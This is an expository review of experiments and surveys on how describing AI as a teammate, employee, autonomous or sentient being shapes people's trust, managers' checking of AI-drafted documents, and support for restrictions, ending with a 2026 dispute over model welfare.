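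The task in the scenario may also matter. In *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* (Deyu Yan, 2026), Chinese participants read about a prospective AI team member and rated their willingness to work with it on a seven-point scale. In one study of 278 people, the AI would help evaluate employees' performance. Half read about a human resources assistant that had a human name and spoke in the first person, and half read about an algorithm. In another study, 180 people read about either a collaboration partner named Archie or a collaboration tool labelled HAP. This scenario did not include a sensitive task like performance evaluation.

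The humanlike description made the AI seem warmer in both studies and more competent in neither. It raised willingness to collaborate only in the second. Yan divided each difference in willingness into parts associated with warmth, with competence and with everything else:

| Effect of the humanlike description on willingness | Evaluating employees | General collaboration |
|---|---:|---:|
| Associated with warmth | +0.115 | +0.157 |
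| Associated with competence | −0.018 | +0.030 |
| Remaining difference | −0.160 | +0.260 |
| Total | −0.063 | +0.447 |

The results in the first column resemble the opposing effects in *What's in a Name?*. A warmer AI seems more attractive to work with, but something else about a humanlike evaluator may put people off, leaving almost no difference overall. This negative effect may not exist, because the 95% confidence interval for the −0.160 runs from −0.429 to +0.107 and so includes zero. If it does exist, employees may prefer to be judged by an algorithm than by a machine that poses as a colleague.

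Deyu Yan also measured willingness before warmth in every study. People who had just said they would work with the AI might then have rated it as warm to be consistent. Dividing the effect into parts therefore shows how the answers were correlated, but cannot establish that warmth changed anybody's willingness. The total effects do not have this problem, because they compare randomly assigned groups. They show that a "partner" can be more welcome than a "tool" in one setting, while a similar description makes no detectable difference in another.

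### Making an AI seem more human without changing trust

A label is a weak way to make an AI seem human, so these experiments might have found larger effects with a stronger method. Two groups of researchers tried a short film and a redesigned chatbot instead of a label.

Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 Americans to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. One video explained how language models predict the next word, another showed what people could use them for, and the third presented them as companions that might genuinely connect with people. Everyone then rated how much language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. The companion video raised the average rating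 to 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 in the other groups, but this was still well below the middle of the scale.

Nine months later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants, who also answered factual questions with help from a fictitious AI called Theta, which sometimes gave wrong or inconsistent answers. The companion video again led people to attribute greater mental capacities to language models, but none of the videos changed how much people relied on Theta overall.

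When Theta's answers were inconsistent, people who had watched the video about machines did rely on them less than other participants. In the cover-letter experiment described earlier, however, people who learned how a writing assistant worked let more errors through. The two results are compatible if knowing that a program only predicts words makes people suspicious of a contradiction but does not help them notice a spelling mistake.

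Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, changed the chatbot itself. In their first study, 1,100 people in ten countries talked for about four minutes with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, mostly about everyday matters such as food. Although they knew it was a chatbot, almost 68% called it somewhat or completely humanlike. When asked to explain in their own words what had made it seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of conversation, 22.5% mentioned its response speed, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness.

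The researchers used these answers to design a second study, with 2,400 people in six countries. Some participants got a chatbot with a human name, informal language and varying response times, and some got one that was warm, showed empathy and asked personal follow-up questions. Others got both sets of features or neither. The version with both scored 0.39 points higher for human likeness on a five-point scale than the version with neither, and people sent it more messages.

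The humanlike redesign did not increase trust. The researchers measured trust by behaviour, using a game with real incentives in which participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI. People entrusted almost exactly as much to the most humanlike chatbot as to the least humanlike one. With about 600 people in each group, the study was large enough to rule out a difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations, so it is much better evidence of no effect than Hoffmann and colleagues' null result with 150 participants. The redesign also did not make the chatbot seem more competent or intelligent, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust depends on those judgements. Harris-Watson's research similarly found that competence matters more than warmth when people evaluate an AI partner, whereas warmth matters more when they choose a human one.

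The averages also hide differences between countries. In Brazil, humanlike design made people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend and to say that they trusted it. In Japan, the version with a human name and informal style but no added warmth made both less likely. These opposite reactions came from different people, whereas one student reading the word "teammate" could feel opposing effects at once.

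These country results are only suggestive because each version had about 100 participants per country and the researchers compared many outcomes. The combined design produced a statistically significant rise in human likeness in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan, although the paper claims the rise occurred across all the sampled countries.

### From willingness to use an AI to willingness to limit it

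Participants in these experiments were never asked to accept or refuse a limit on an AI. The experiments measured whether people found an AI useful, trusted it or would work with it, and in the vignette studies the AI was hypothetical. A lower rating for a "teammate" therefore does not show that people want tighter control over it. Suppose that 80 of 100 employees would use an agent called a tool, and 40 of those 80 would require it to ask before spending money. If only 60 would use the same agent when it is called a teammate, and 30 of those 60 would require this, the number of people willing to use the agent falls by a quarter, but the share of users who want the limit is still half.

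The path through agency is especially hard to apply to containment. An agent that seems better at planning may seem more useful, which is a reason to give it more access. It may also seem more threatening, as Pauketat and colleagues found for AI described as autonomous, which is a reason to give it less. We can't tell from the +0.10 for usefulness which reason would matter more when somebody sets the agent's permissions.

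The points game comes closest to such a decision, because a participant who hands over 80 points instead of 20 puts more at the AI's disposal, much as a manager does by raising an agent's spending limit. If a humanlike manner made people careless with limits in general, the most humanlike chatbot should have received more points, but it did not. This counts against a large general effect of human likeness on what people entrust to an AI. However, the participants had only chatted with the AI about everyday subjects, and they could not watch what it did with the points or take them back, so the result leaves open whether they would check a humanlike agent's work less closely.

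Containment may itself affect how willing people are to accept an AI. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on teams of people and AI, reports that people become less willing to adopt an AI as it takes on more responsibility, but less so when they can observe or override it. An employee might welcome an AI teammate because she can overrule it, just as the developers in *Let the Agent Do It?* were more willing to grant permissions inside a sandbox. In that case, acceptance of the AI and of limits on it would rise together.

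However, it is easy to like an override that has no downside. To test whether the label changes what people will give up for control, an experimenter could have everyone work with the same agent under different labels and let them choose between automatic approval and a review that adds, say, ten minutes to each job. The experimenter would need to ask about agency, experience and job security before people chose, because people asked afterwards might give answers that justify their choice.

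## Managers checking the work of an "AI employee"

Most participants in the labelling experiments rated an AI without having to look for its mistakes. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave managers identical documents with planted errors and described the drafter as a tool, an AI employee or a human employee. This is close to the ideal test of whether people check a colleague's work less carefully than a tool's. Emma Wiles teaches business at Boston University, and her co-authors work for the research institute of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on using AI.

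### How many companies call an agent an employee

The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, most of them in the United States. Among them, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on an organisational chart or something similar. One logistics executive described an agent that had a job description, performance targets and peer status on its team.

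These figures are shares of managers, not companies. Large companies employ more managers and were more likely to put agents on the chart, so the share of companies that did so is probably lower than 23%.

Companies that put AI agents on the organisation chart may still call AI a tool. Among managers at these companies, 51% said their organisation presented AI as a teammate, and 76% said it presented AI as a tool. At other companies, the figures were 24% and 56%. Many employees therefore hear AI described both ways.

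In *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025), a study by MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG that BCG also sponsored, 76% of executives considered AI agents closer to coworkers than to tools. Ferrazzi and Smith (2026) cite this figure in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*. The 76% and the 31% can both be right, because the first describes what executives think and the second describes what managers hear from their leaders.

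A company can also go further in treating AI as an employee than its customers or staff will accept. In July 2024 the software company Lattice announced that it would be the first to give AI workers official employee records, according to Every's *What Happens When AI Joins the Org Chart*. Its chief executive, Sarah Franklin, said companies would onboard these workers, train them, set them goals and manage them like people. Lattice had laid off 15% of its human staff, and after a public backlash it retreated from some of the "rights" it had planned for digital employees, as Rogelberg (2026) recounts in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*.

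The backlash is weak evidence about people's views on containment. Someone could object to an agent having an employee record and still want all the supervision that came with it, such as setting goals and managing performance.

### Three descriptions of the same drafts

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers returned for the experiment. Bedard's trial registry entry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), dates the experiment to January 2026. The researchers excluded 44 people who failed an attention check, which left 813. Managers in human resources received five job descriptions, and those in finance received five budget documents. They had 20 minutes to review as many as they could and flag the errors.

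The researchers randomly assigned each manager to one of three descriptions of where the drafts came from. In the first, the manager had produced them with an AI tool they had recently started using. In the second, the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that had joined the manager's team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's organisational chart. In the third, they came from Alex, a human employee who had also joined the team six months earlier and had the same place on the chart.

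The main measure of accuracy combines two quantities. Recall is the share of the errors that a manager caught, and precision is the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors. Together they give the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For example, suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 12 passages, 8 of which are real errors. Her recall is 8/20, or 0.40, her precision is 8/12, or 0.67, and her F1 score is 0.50. A manager who flagged every line would have perfect recall but a low F1 score, because most of the flags would be wrong.

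After the review, managers could ask for somebody else to check the documents as well. When nothing was at stake, 97% of the tool group asked for this. The researchers had expected most managers to say yes, so they had also planned a second version of the question that put tickets, the experiment's reward, at stake. Managers who requested another review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Managers who declined kept the tickets they had.

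Let *q* be the chance that the manager caught fewer than half of the errors. Requesting a second review earns her 3*q* − 3(1 − *q*) = 6*q* − 3 tickets on average, which is positive when *q* is above one half. She should therefore request one whenever she thinks she probably missed most of the errors. In the tool group, the average manager caught 41% of the errors, but only 46% of managers requested a second review.

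Managers also divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the organisation's leaders and the AI system. Finally, they recommended how much authority an assistant like the one in their scenario should have, ranging from making decisions alone to not being used at all.

### No effect on average, and a large one in some companies

Across all 813 managers, the "AI employee" label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. Its estimated effect on the F1 score was close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval extending about four points in either direction on a 100-point scale. Managers gave the human employee's drafts almost exactly the same scrutiny as the other two sets.

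The results were different for managers whose own companies had put AI agents on the chart. The table shows how each label changed the outcomes compared with the "AI tool" description.

| | "AI employee", all managers | "AI employee", companies with agents on the chart | "Human employee", companies with agents on the chart |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| F1 score (points out of 100) | −0.4 | −6.9 | +5.2 |
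| Requests for further review, with tickets at stake (percentage points) | +2.6 | +22.1 | −13.7 |
| Responsibility managers assigned to themselves (points out of 100) | −1.7 | −9.3 | +6.2 |

In the companies with agents on the chart, the tool group's average F1 score was 0.44, so the fall of about seven points is a 16% decline. Requests for further review rose from 50% to 72%, a 44% increase. Managers in these companies also assigned about eight more points of responsibility to the AI system when it was called an "employee".

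The average effect is near zero, despite the 6.9-point drop at companies with agents on the org chart, because most managers worked at other companies. At companies without agents on the chart, the label was associated with an F1 score 1.5 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Weighting the two effects by each group's share of the survey gives 0.23 × (−6.9) + 0.77 × 1.5, or −0.4, the average effect in the table.

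Even in the affected companies, the label did not cause most of the missed errors. Managers there missed about 63% of the errors when they read about a tool and about 70% when they read about an AI employee. Removing the word "employee" would help them catch about seven more errors in every 100, while a better way of reviewing documents might help them catch many more.

### Passing on the work without trusting the agent more

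The "AI employee" label did not make managers more confident in signing off on ALEX-3's drafts, and in companies with agents on the org chart it made them more likely to ask for another review. These results don't fit the usual explanation that people check a teammate less because they trust it more. Managers who trusted the drafts more should have been more confident in signing off and less likely to want a second opinion.

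Wiles and colleagues propose that the label changes whose job the checking seems to be. A manager who drafts a budget with a tool is its author and expects to correct it. When an employee drafts the budget, the employee seems to the manager at least partly responsible for the mistakes. Wiles told HCAMag, in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, that managers in the second situation did not necessarily think the work was good, but felt "it's already not my job".

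Some companies already talk about errors in this way. According to Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, one manager told the researchers that when something went wrong, people asked why an agent named Kevin had made a mistake. But nobody can discipline Kevin or withhold a bonus, so the responsibility people assign to the agent has no consequences unless somebody else takes it on. The designers whom Vishwarupe and colleagues interviewed also could not say who owned the result of work with AI teammates.

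The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. Managers assigned responsibility after finishing the review, so some who knew they had been careless may have assigned more of it to the AI as an excuse. The scenarios also differed, because the manager had used the tool to draft the documents, whereas ALEX-3 had drafted them as a direct report. Managers who accepted less responsibility for ALEX-3's work were therefore partly reading the scenario correctly. But delegation alone does not explain the shift. Alex had also drafted the documents as a direct report, and in companies with agents on the chart, managers who read about Alex accepted slightly more responsibility than those who read about the tool.

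### Does the second review make up for the first?

The managers who caught fewer errors still exercised oversight by asking for another review, and they were often right to ask. In companies with agents on the org chart, the "AI employee" label raised the share of managers whose choice of whether to ask matched their actual performance from about 51% to about 68%. They may not have judged their own work any better, because when the average manager misses most of the errors, anyone who asks for help more often will usually be right.

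Whether the documents end up with more errors depends on the second reviewer, whom the experiment did not include. Suppose that this person catches 37% of whatever errors remain, the same share that managers in these companies caught in the tool group. Suppose also that managers who ask for help have missed as many errors as those who do not. Under the "tool" label, the first review catches 37% of the errors and half of the documents get a second review, so the total caught is

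0.37 + 0.63 × 0.50 × 0.37 ≈ 0.49.

Under the "AI employee" label, the first review catches 30% and 72% of the documents get a second one:

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.72 × 0.37 ≈ 0.49.

The 22 additional reviews for every 100 sets of documents would almost exactly make up for the weaker first check. If each took the full 20 minutes, they would add a little over seven hours of work. Matthew Kropp, one of the BCG researchers, told Rogelberg that passing on responsibility in this way creates extra work for the rest of the organisation.

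The second reviewer could easily do worse than in this example. The errors that the first manager missed are probably harder to find than average, and the second reviewer may assume that the first caught the important ones. If the second reviewer caught only 20% of the remaining errors, reviewers would catch about 40% of all errors in the "AI employee" documents and about 43% in the "tool" documents. Requesting further review protects quality only if the next reviewer has enough time and knowledge.

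### Reasons to doubt the difference between companies

The researchers randomly assigned the descriptions, but they could not randomly assign managers to companies that had agents on the chart. They can therefore estimate the label's effect within those companies, but cannot establish that the chart is why the label mattered there and not elsewhere.

Companies with agents on the chart were larger than the others and more often in technology or finance, and their managers used AI more. Wiles and colleagues repeated the analysis for daily use of AI, the technology industry and company size, and none of these produced the same pattern. They did not report a similar test for seniority, although 43% of respondents from companies with agents on the chart held the lowest of three management ranks, compared with 30% elsewhere. Junior managers have more people above them to pass decisions to, so rank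 might explain some of the additional requests for review.

The group is also small. If 23% of the 813 managers worked at such companies, it had about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each description. The label lowered the F1 score by 8.4 points more in these companies than in others, but the 95% confidence interval is about 1 to 16 points. The difference in requests for review is better established, with an interval of about 8 to 42 percentage points. The interval for the difference in how much responsibility managers assigned to themselves includes zero.

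Dividing a sample in several ways also makes a chance finding more likely. Wiles and colleagues report four such divisions. If none of the four mattered and they were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test for a given outcome is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. They had a reason to expect this result, since a label should matter more to people whose employers take it seriously. But Heil (2026), in a post also called *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, notes that this division was not the primary one they had registered in advance.

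The descriptions differed in more than the label. The managers had only recently started using the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, and it may be sensible to check a newer program more closely, whatever it is called. But if this were the main cause, managers in companies without agents on the chart should also have checked ALEX-3 less, and they did not. The comparison with Alex also avoids the problem, because Alex and ALEX-3 had both been on the team for six months. In companies with agents on the chart, managers who read about ALEX-3 scored about 12 points lower than those who read about Alex.

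That comparison has its own, smaller flaw. The scenario described Alex as a recent hire from a similar role at another company, which may have prompted managers to look for a newcomer's mistakes, but it did not describe ALEX-3 that way. Managers whose companies do have agents on the organization chart may also assume that someone tested an agent before adding it, so its drafts need less checking. That assumption would be wrong in the experiment, where the drafts were identical, but it might be right in a real workplace.

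A follow-up could separate these possibilities by giving the tool and the AI employee the same length of service and test results, and varying only the name, the reporting line and the place on the chart. It would need several hundred managers from companies that already have agents on the chart, because about 60 per description is too few to measure a seven-point difference precisely.

### How the result spread without its limits

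Many accounts of the experiment present an effect found in one group of companies as an effect on managers in general. A summary of the researchers' Harvard Business Review article, *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), says that managers found 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee, but doesn't mention the subgroup or the null average effect. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, repeats the 18% figure in the same way, as do Ferrazzi and Smith. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* reports that managers as a whole are 16% worse at spotting agents' mistakes, and it misreports 23% of managers as 23% of firms.

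The data rule out an 18% drop in the share of errors the average manager catches. Managers who read about the tool caught 41% of the errors, so an 18% drop would be more than seven percentage points. The estimated average change was −0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to +4. An employer with no agents on its organization chart therefore has little reason to expect that calling one an employee will make managers noticeably worse at checking its work, at least at first.

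The later versions of the paper do not change this. HCAMag covers the July 2026 version, in which the decline is still about 16% and the label barely affected most managers. Heil, writing in November about a retitled version, reports that managers caught 17% fewer errors, with the same shifts in responsibility and requests for review. The percentages vary partly because they measure different things. The 16% in the March version is the fall in the F1 score, which also counts false alarms, while the share of errors that managers caught fell by about 19%.

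Press accounts also give the label a larger effect on people's feelings than the March version of the paper supports. Rogelberg reports that managers who read about the AI employee were 7% more concerned about AI replacing them and had 10% less trust in how their workplace would use it. In the March version, the label had no detectable effect on job insecurity. Managers in the survey did feel less secure and less trusting when their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, but this is a correlation, and those leaders may also be the ones most eager to replace people with AI.

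### Whether employers supervise agents like staff

Calling an agent an employee doesn't have to weaken oversight, because companies supervise their employees too. In *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, Fuller (2026) recommends treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluations, and argues that this would help leaders decide which work to leave to people. Spinellis, in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, also compares delegating to an agent with delegating to a person.

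Most managers in the experiment reviewed drafts about equally well whether they came from the AI employee, the human employee or the tool. But in the companies that had gone furthest in treating agents as staff, managers checked the work of the AI employee, ALEX-3, less well than that of the human employee, Alex, and were more likely to pass it on to somebody else. Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers treat such agents neither as tools nor as human subordinates.

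Managers may have less to gain from correcting an agent than an employee. When a manager shows a new employee what was wrong with a budget, the employee's next one should be better. Managers who read about Alex were about eight percentage points more willing to give feedback or coaching than those who read about the tool, while the "AI employee" label made no reliable difference. If a manager thinks ALEX-3 will not learn from a correction, each check is worth doing only for the errors it catches in the document at hand.

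The word "employee" also doesn't specify how much supervision an agent should get. Ferrazzi and Smith describe people who treat agents as tools, interns, service providers, teammates or experts. A manager checks an intern's work closely and gradually gives the intern more duties, but may defer to an expert. Two managers could both say they treat an agent like a member of staff, even if only one of them reads its work. Ferrazzi and Smith conclude that companies should keep calling agents teammates but state what an agent may decide and who reviews it.

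Managers did distinguish an AI employee from a person when deciding how much authority to give it. In the tool group, 43% would have let the assistant make at least some decisions without human intervention. The "AI employee" label raised this by about six percentage points, which could be due to chance, while the human employee's label raised it by 23. This was the experiment's closest measure of how tightly managers think an agent should be contained. The answers suggest that managers can pay less attention to an AI employee's work without wanting to give it a person's freedom to act, although the assistant was fictional and being strict had no downside for them.

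Employers can also limit an agent without relying on a manager's attention. Wiles and colleagues describe an invented agent called Heath Ledger that handles a finance department's incoming invoices. It can match an invoice to an order, ask for missing documents and schedule a payment, but a human manager has to approve the payment before it goes out. A clerk in the same department might well work under the same rule.

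Such a limit is easier to enforce if the agent has its own account. If Heath Ledger logged in as the finance manager, it would have all her access, including the power to release payments. The payment system would record its actions as hers, and switching off the account would lock her out too. With a separate account, the company can withhold the power to pay, see which actions the agent took, and suspend it without interrupting anyone else's work. This follows the advice of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners to give an agent only the privileges its function needs. The limit works the same way whether staff see Heath Ledger as a colleague or a program.

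Preventing an agent from sending payments does not remove the need for careful review, because the manager who approves them may still approve a wrong one. Suppose the agent misreads an invoice for $1,200 as $12,000 and prepares the payment. If the manager assumes that the "AI employee" has already checked the amount and approves the payment, the company will overpay.

At least one large employer calls its AI agents employees but says it oversees them like its other technology. The bank BNY launched its first "digital employee" in 2025. Its chief information officer, Leigh-Ann Russell, told Ferrazzi and Smith that the bank monitors these agents continuously, as rigorously as the rest of its technology, and that people remain accountable for them. This is the company's own description, and we cannot tell from it how carefully BNY's staff check the agents' work.

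Other companies have not yet decided how to govern agents. According to UNLEASH (2025), 58% of the leading adopters in the MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG survey wanted changes to governance structures within three years. HCAMag cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of organisations were at least experimenting with agents, but most had not yet redesigned their workflows and governance around them.

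Wiles and colleagues recommend that every agent have a named person who answers for its work, that companies set minimum standards for reviewing high-stakes decisions, and that a request for another review add to the first check rather than replace it. If managers check an AI employee less because the job seems to be somebody else's, naming the responsible person addresses the cause. Kropp told Rogelberg that companies may still name their agents and put them on the org chart, as long as they manage the resulting change in behaviour.

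Nobody has tested whether naming a responsible person restores careful checking. Accepting responsibility may not be enough, since many of the developers in Ververs and colleagues' survey accepted it but would still leave most of the reviewing to the agent. Researchers could repeat the experiment in companies with agents on the org chart and tell half of the managers who read about ALEX-3 that they will be held personally responsible for any error in its drafts. If those managers caught as many errors as the managers who read about a tool, companies could keep the "employee" label and fix the problem by assigning responsibility clearly.

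## Describing an AI as autonomous or as sentient: sympathy, fear and support for restrictions

An agent's job title doesn't show whether it can choose its own goals or feel anything. People's beliefs about these abilities could matter more than the title when they decide how tightly to contain the agent, because they may want to protect something that can suffer and restrict something that can act against them. Pauketat and colleagues separated the two beliefs by describing the same AI as autonomous, as sentient (able to sense and feel), as both or as neither. These properties correspond roughly to agency and experience, the two dimensions of mind perception.

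### Four versions of one assistant

The researchers ran three pilot studies with 374 Americans to find out what people understand by the two words. Participants associated autonomy with independence, self-control and making one's own choices. They associated sentience mainly with pain, pleasure and moods, but also with self-awareness, human-like intelligence and free will. Many people therefore seem to imagine a sentient being as partly autonomous, which makes the effects of the two ideas hard to separate.

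In four further experiments, 2,702 American adults read about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and searches for information. The autonomous Corion could turn itself on at any time, while the version without autonomy stayed off until somebody turned it on. When a cool breeze lowered the temperature of the room, the autonomous Corion turned itself on and gave up its calculations to read about wind and heat. The sentient Corion had moods and took intense pleasure in the breeze, whereas the version without sentience felt nothing.

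The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience, while the third and fourth used all four combinations of the two. In the first two experiments, everyone read that Corion had to take the blame for a mistake and work overtime after its colleagues had stopped. Corion had a boss and colleagues in every version, so the differences between groups came from its supposed capacities rather than its role.

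After rating Corion's autonomy, sentience and mind, participants answered questions about AI in general. Two sets of questions measured moral consideration. One covered how people should treat AI, for example whether it is wrong to damage an AI physically without its consent, and the other covered whether fairness considerations apply to AI. A third set measured how harmful participants thought AI might be, and a fourth measured their support for banning certain advanced developments, such as AI-enhanced humans. This last set is the study's only measure of restrictions, and it concerns what developers may create, not whether to monitor Corion, limit its access or switch it off.

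### Large effects on beliefs, small ones on attitudes

Pauketat and colleagues pooled the results of all seven measures across the four experiments. Describing Corion as sentient had a larger average effect than describing it as autonomous, shifting answers by 0.90 standard deviations compared with 0.70. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.16 to 0.26.

These averages are much larger than the effect on any attitude because they include whether participants believed the description. In the first experiment, calling Corion autonomous raised the average rating of its autonomy from about 12 to 75 points out of 100, an effect of 3.2 standard deviations, but raised the perceived harmfulness of AI by only 0.28 standard deviations. Across the four sets of questions about AI in general, the average effect was 0.29 for autonomy in the first experiment and 0.28 for sentience in the second.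 Sentience had the larger overall average in those two experiments only because of what people believed about Corion itself.

The table shows the effects on attitudes to AI in general, in standard deviations. The figures for the third and fourth experiments are approximate conversions from the paper's test statistics.

| | Autonomy, exp. 1 | Autonomy, exp. 3 | Autonomy, exp. 4 | Sentience, exp. 2 | Sentience, exp. 3 | Sentience, exp. 4 |
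|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People should treat AI well | +0.44 | +0.22 | +0.24 | +0.24† | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Fairness applies to AI | +0.33 | +0.14† | +0.18 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.24 |
| AI may be harmful | +0.28 | +0.24 | +0.11 | +0.32 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Support for bans | +0.12† | near 0 | near 0 | +0.30 | −0.15 | near 0 |

† Not statistically significant. "Near 0" means less than 0.1 in either direction, and none of these effects was significant.

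Both descriptions increased moral consideration. Sentience increased it more in the third and fourth experiments, which compared the two directly, though the difference in the fourth was small. In the fourth experiment, an AI with both properties did not reliably receive more consideration than an AI with only one.

Describing an AI as autonomous made it seem more harmful in every experiment that varied autonomy. Describing it as sentient did so only in the second experiment, which did not specify whether Corion was autonomous. Participants who read about the sentient version rated its autonomy about 37 points higher, so they may have feared the autonomy they assumed it had. When the later experiments specified both properties, sentience had no detectable effect on perceived harm.

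Describing an AI as autonomous did not measurably change support for bans. Describing it as sentient raised support in the second experiment, lowered it in the third and left it unchanged in the fourth. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the arrival of ChatGPT before the third experiment may have changed people's reactions, or that separating sentience from autonomy clashed with how people normally think of them. The researchers removed the explicit labels in the fourth experiment, and the negative effect disappeared. If we weight the three results by the number of participants, the average effect of sentience on support for bans is practically zero.

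### Could sympathy and fear cancel out?

Describing an AI as autonomous made people both more worried and more sympathetic, which may have had opposite effects on their support for bans. In the third experiment, autonomy raised perceived harm by 0.24 standard deviations, and perceived harm had a correlation of 0.45 with support for bans. If this relationship were causal, the added fear would raise support by 0.24 × 0.45, or about 0.11 standard deviations. Autonomy also raised the belief that people should treat AI well by 0.22 standard deviations. If each standard deviation of this belief lowered support for bans by 0.5, sympathy would reduce support by 0.11, and the two effects would roughly cancel.

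The 0.5 is invented, however, and the paper's main text gives no estimate of how moral concern affects support for bans. The effect could go in either direction, since someone who believes that an AI could suffer may oppose switching off an existing one but support a ban on creating more, to spare them suffering.

A simpler explanation is that the fear was too slight to change policy views measurably. In the fourth experiment, describing an AI as autonomous raised perceived harm by 0.11, and perceived harm correlated with support for bans at 0.58. Even with no sympathy, we would expect support for bans to rise by only about 0.06. An experiment would need more than 8,000 people to have a good chance of detecting that increase, and this one had 1,451. The data therefore do not establish that sympathy and fear offset each other.

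Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people may also see little connection between one office assistant and a global ban. Asking people about limits on Corion itself would be more informative. They have a practical reason to want a more secure off switch for the autonomous version, since it can turn itself on at any time, and a reason to hesitate before switching off the sentient version.

### Public support for bans and for milder limits

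People can see an AI as dangerous and still prefer milder restrictions to a ban. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers about AI that can perceive and feel from a first-person point of view. The median member of the public put the probability that such AI already existed at 5%, and the median researcher put it at 1%. For 2100, the figures were 60% and 70%.

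| Share who agreed, about AI with subjective experience | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---:|---:|
| It is more dangerous to humanity than AI without it | 59% | 46% |
| Developers should never choose to build it | 41% | 17% |
| Governments should regulate it now | 66% | 41% |
| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 85% | 68% |

The public favoured restrictions more than researchers did on every item in the table. But only 31% of the public wanted governments to ban such systems, while 41% of the public and 66% of researchers opposed a ban. Since 59% of the public thought the systems more dangerous, at least 28% must have thought so without supporting a ban. Pauketat and colleagues asked only about bans, so they could have missed an effect of fear on support for regulation or safeguards. The question about safeguards was vague, as it did not specify the risks or who faced them.

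In the later Corion experiments, sentience alone did not make AI seem more harmful. The 59% may be consistent with this result, because survey respondents could imagine any kind of AI, and many may have pictured a sentient one that also had a will of its own. The pilot participants likewise associated sentience with free will.

The public was also more sympathetic than researchers on at least one question. When asked about an AI that they were confident had subjective experience, 49% of the public supported "computing rights", compared with 35% of researchers. These rights include maintenance and access to energy, and an AI with a right to energy might be hard to switch off lawfully. Americans as a group are therefore both more fearful of such AI than researchers and more willing to grant it rights that could make containment harder. The published percentages do not show whether the same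 people hold both views, as they would have to for sympathy to offset fear within one person.

### Who takes the blame

Seeing an AI as a being with a mind may also change whom people blame when it does harm. Strong majorities of both groups in Dreksler and colleagues' survey thought an AI with subjective experience should be accountable for its actions. People are less sure about existing chatbots. The UK AI Security Institute's *Should AI systems behave like people?* surveyed about 1,500 British adults in March 2024 about chatbots such as ChatGPT. They were evenly divided on whether an AI could take responsibility for its actions, and "neither agree nor disagree" or "don't know" was the most common response to all four questions about accountability. Many were also unsure whether to blame the AI or its developers when it did something wrong.

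People can blame an AI even when they think it has little capacity for feeling. Participants in Ladak and colleagues' study, who saw little feeling in any AI, rated a Tesla with its Full Self-Driving software about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee, though less responsible than a corporation. The researchers warn that blame could shift away from an AI's developers. Such a shift could affect containment, because a company that expects blame for an agent's mistakes has a reason to limit what the agent can do. But people who blame the agent itself might also be quicker to demand that it be switched off, though neither study tested this.

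On balance, the British respondents thought it wrong to be rude or insulting to a chatbot, but 61% opposed letting one express joy or loneliness, and 19% were in favour. People can therefore support being polite to a chatbot without accepting that it has feelings or wanting it to behave as if it did.

### The 2026 dispute over model welfare

In October 2026, Anthropic announced a formal rule that extends this concern about manners. From 12 November, its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, but only in extreme cases. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that the rule exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark themes in fiction, and the testing and study of models.

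Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn users who break its rules, or to limit or end their access. Claude can also end an abusive conversation. Anthropic first gave this ability to two of its models in August 2025, for use as a last resort. Goa notes that the company has published no figures on how often this happens.

Anthropic bases its case on uncertainty. In the constitution, a document it uses to train Claude's values and behaviour, the company writes that it does not know whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally, but considers the possibility serious enough to warrant caution. Goa cites researcher Kyle Fish's 2025 estimate of a 15% chance that Claude was conscious. A rule against pointless cruelty barely restricts users, so even a much smaller chance might justify it.

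The philosopher Robert Long offers related reasons for asking models about their welfare. His organisation, Eleos AI Research, works with Anthropic to interview Claude about its preferences and well-being. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle* reports that Long thinks people should treat the answers sceptically. But he argues that they could become more meaningful as models become more capable, and that asking sets a good precedent in case AI becomes conscious.

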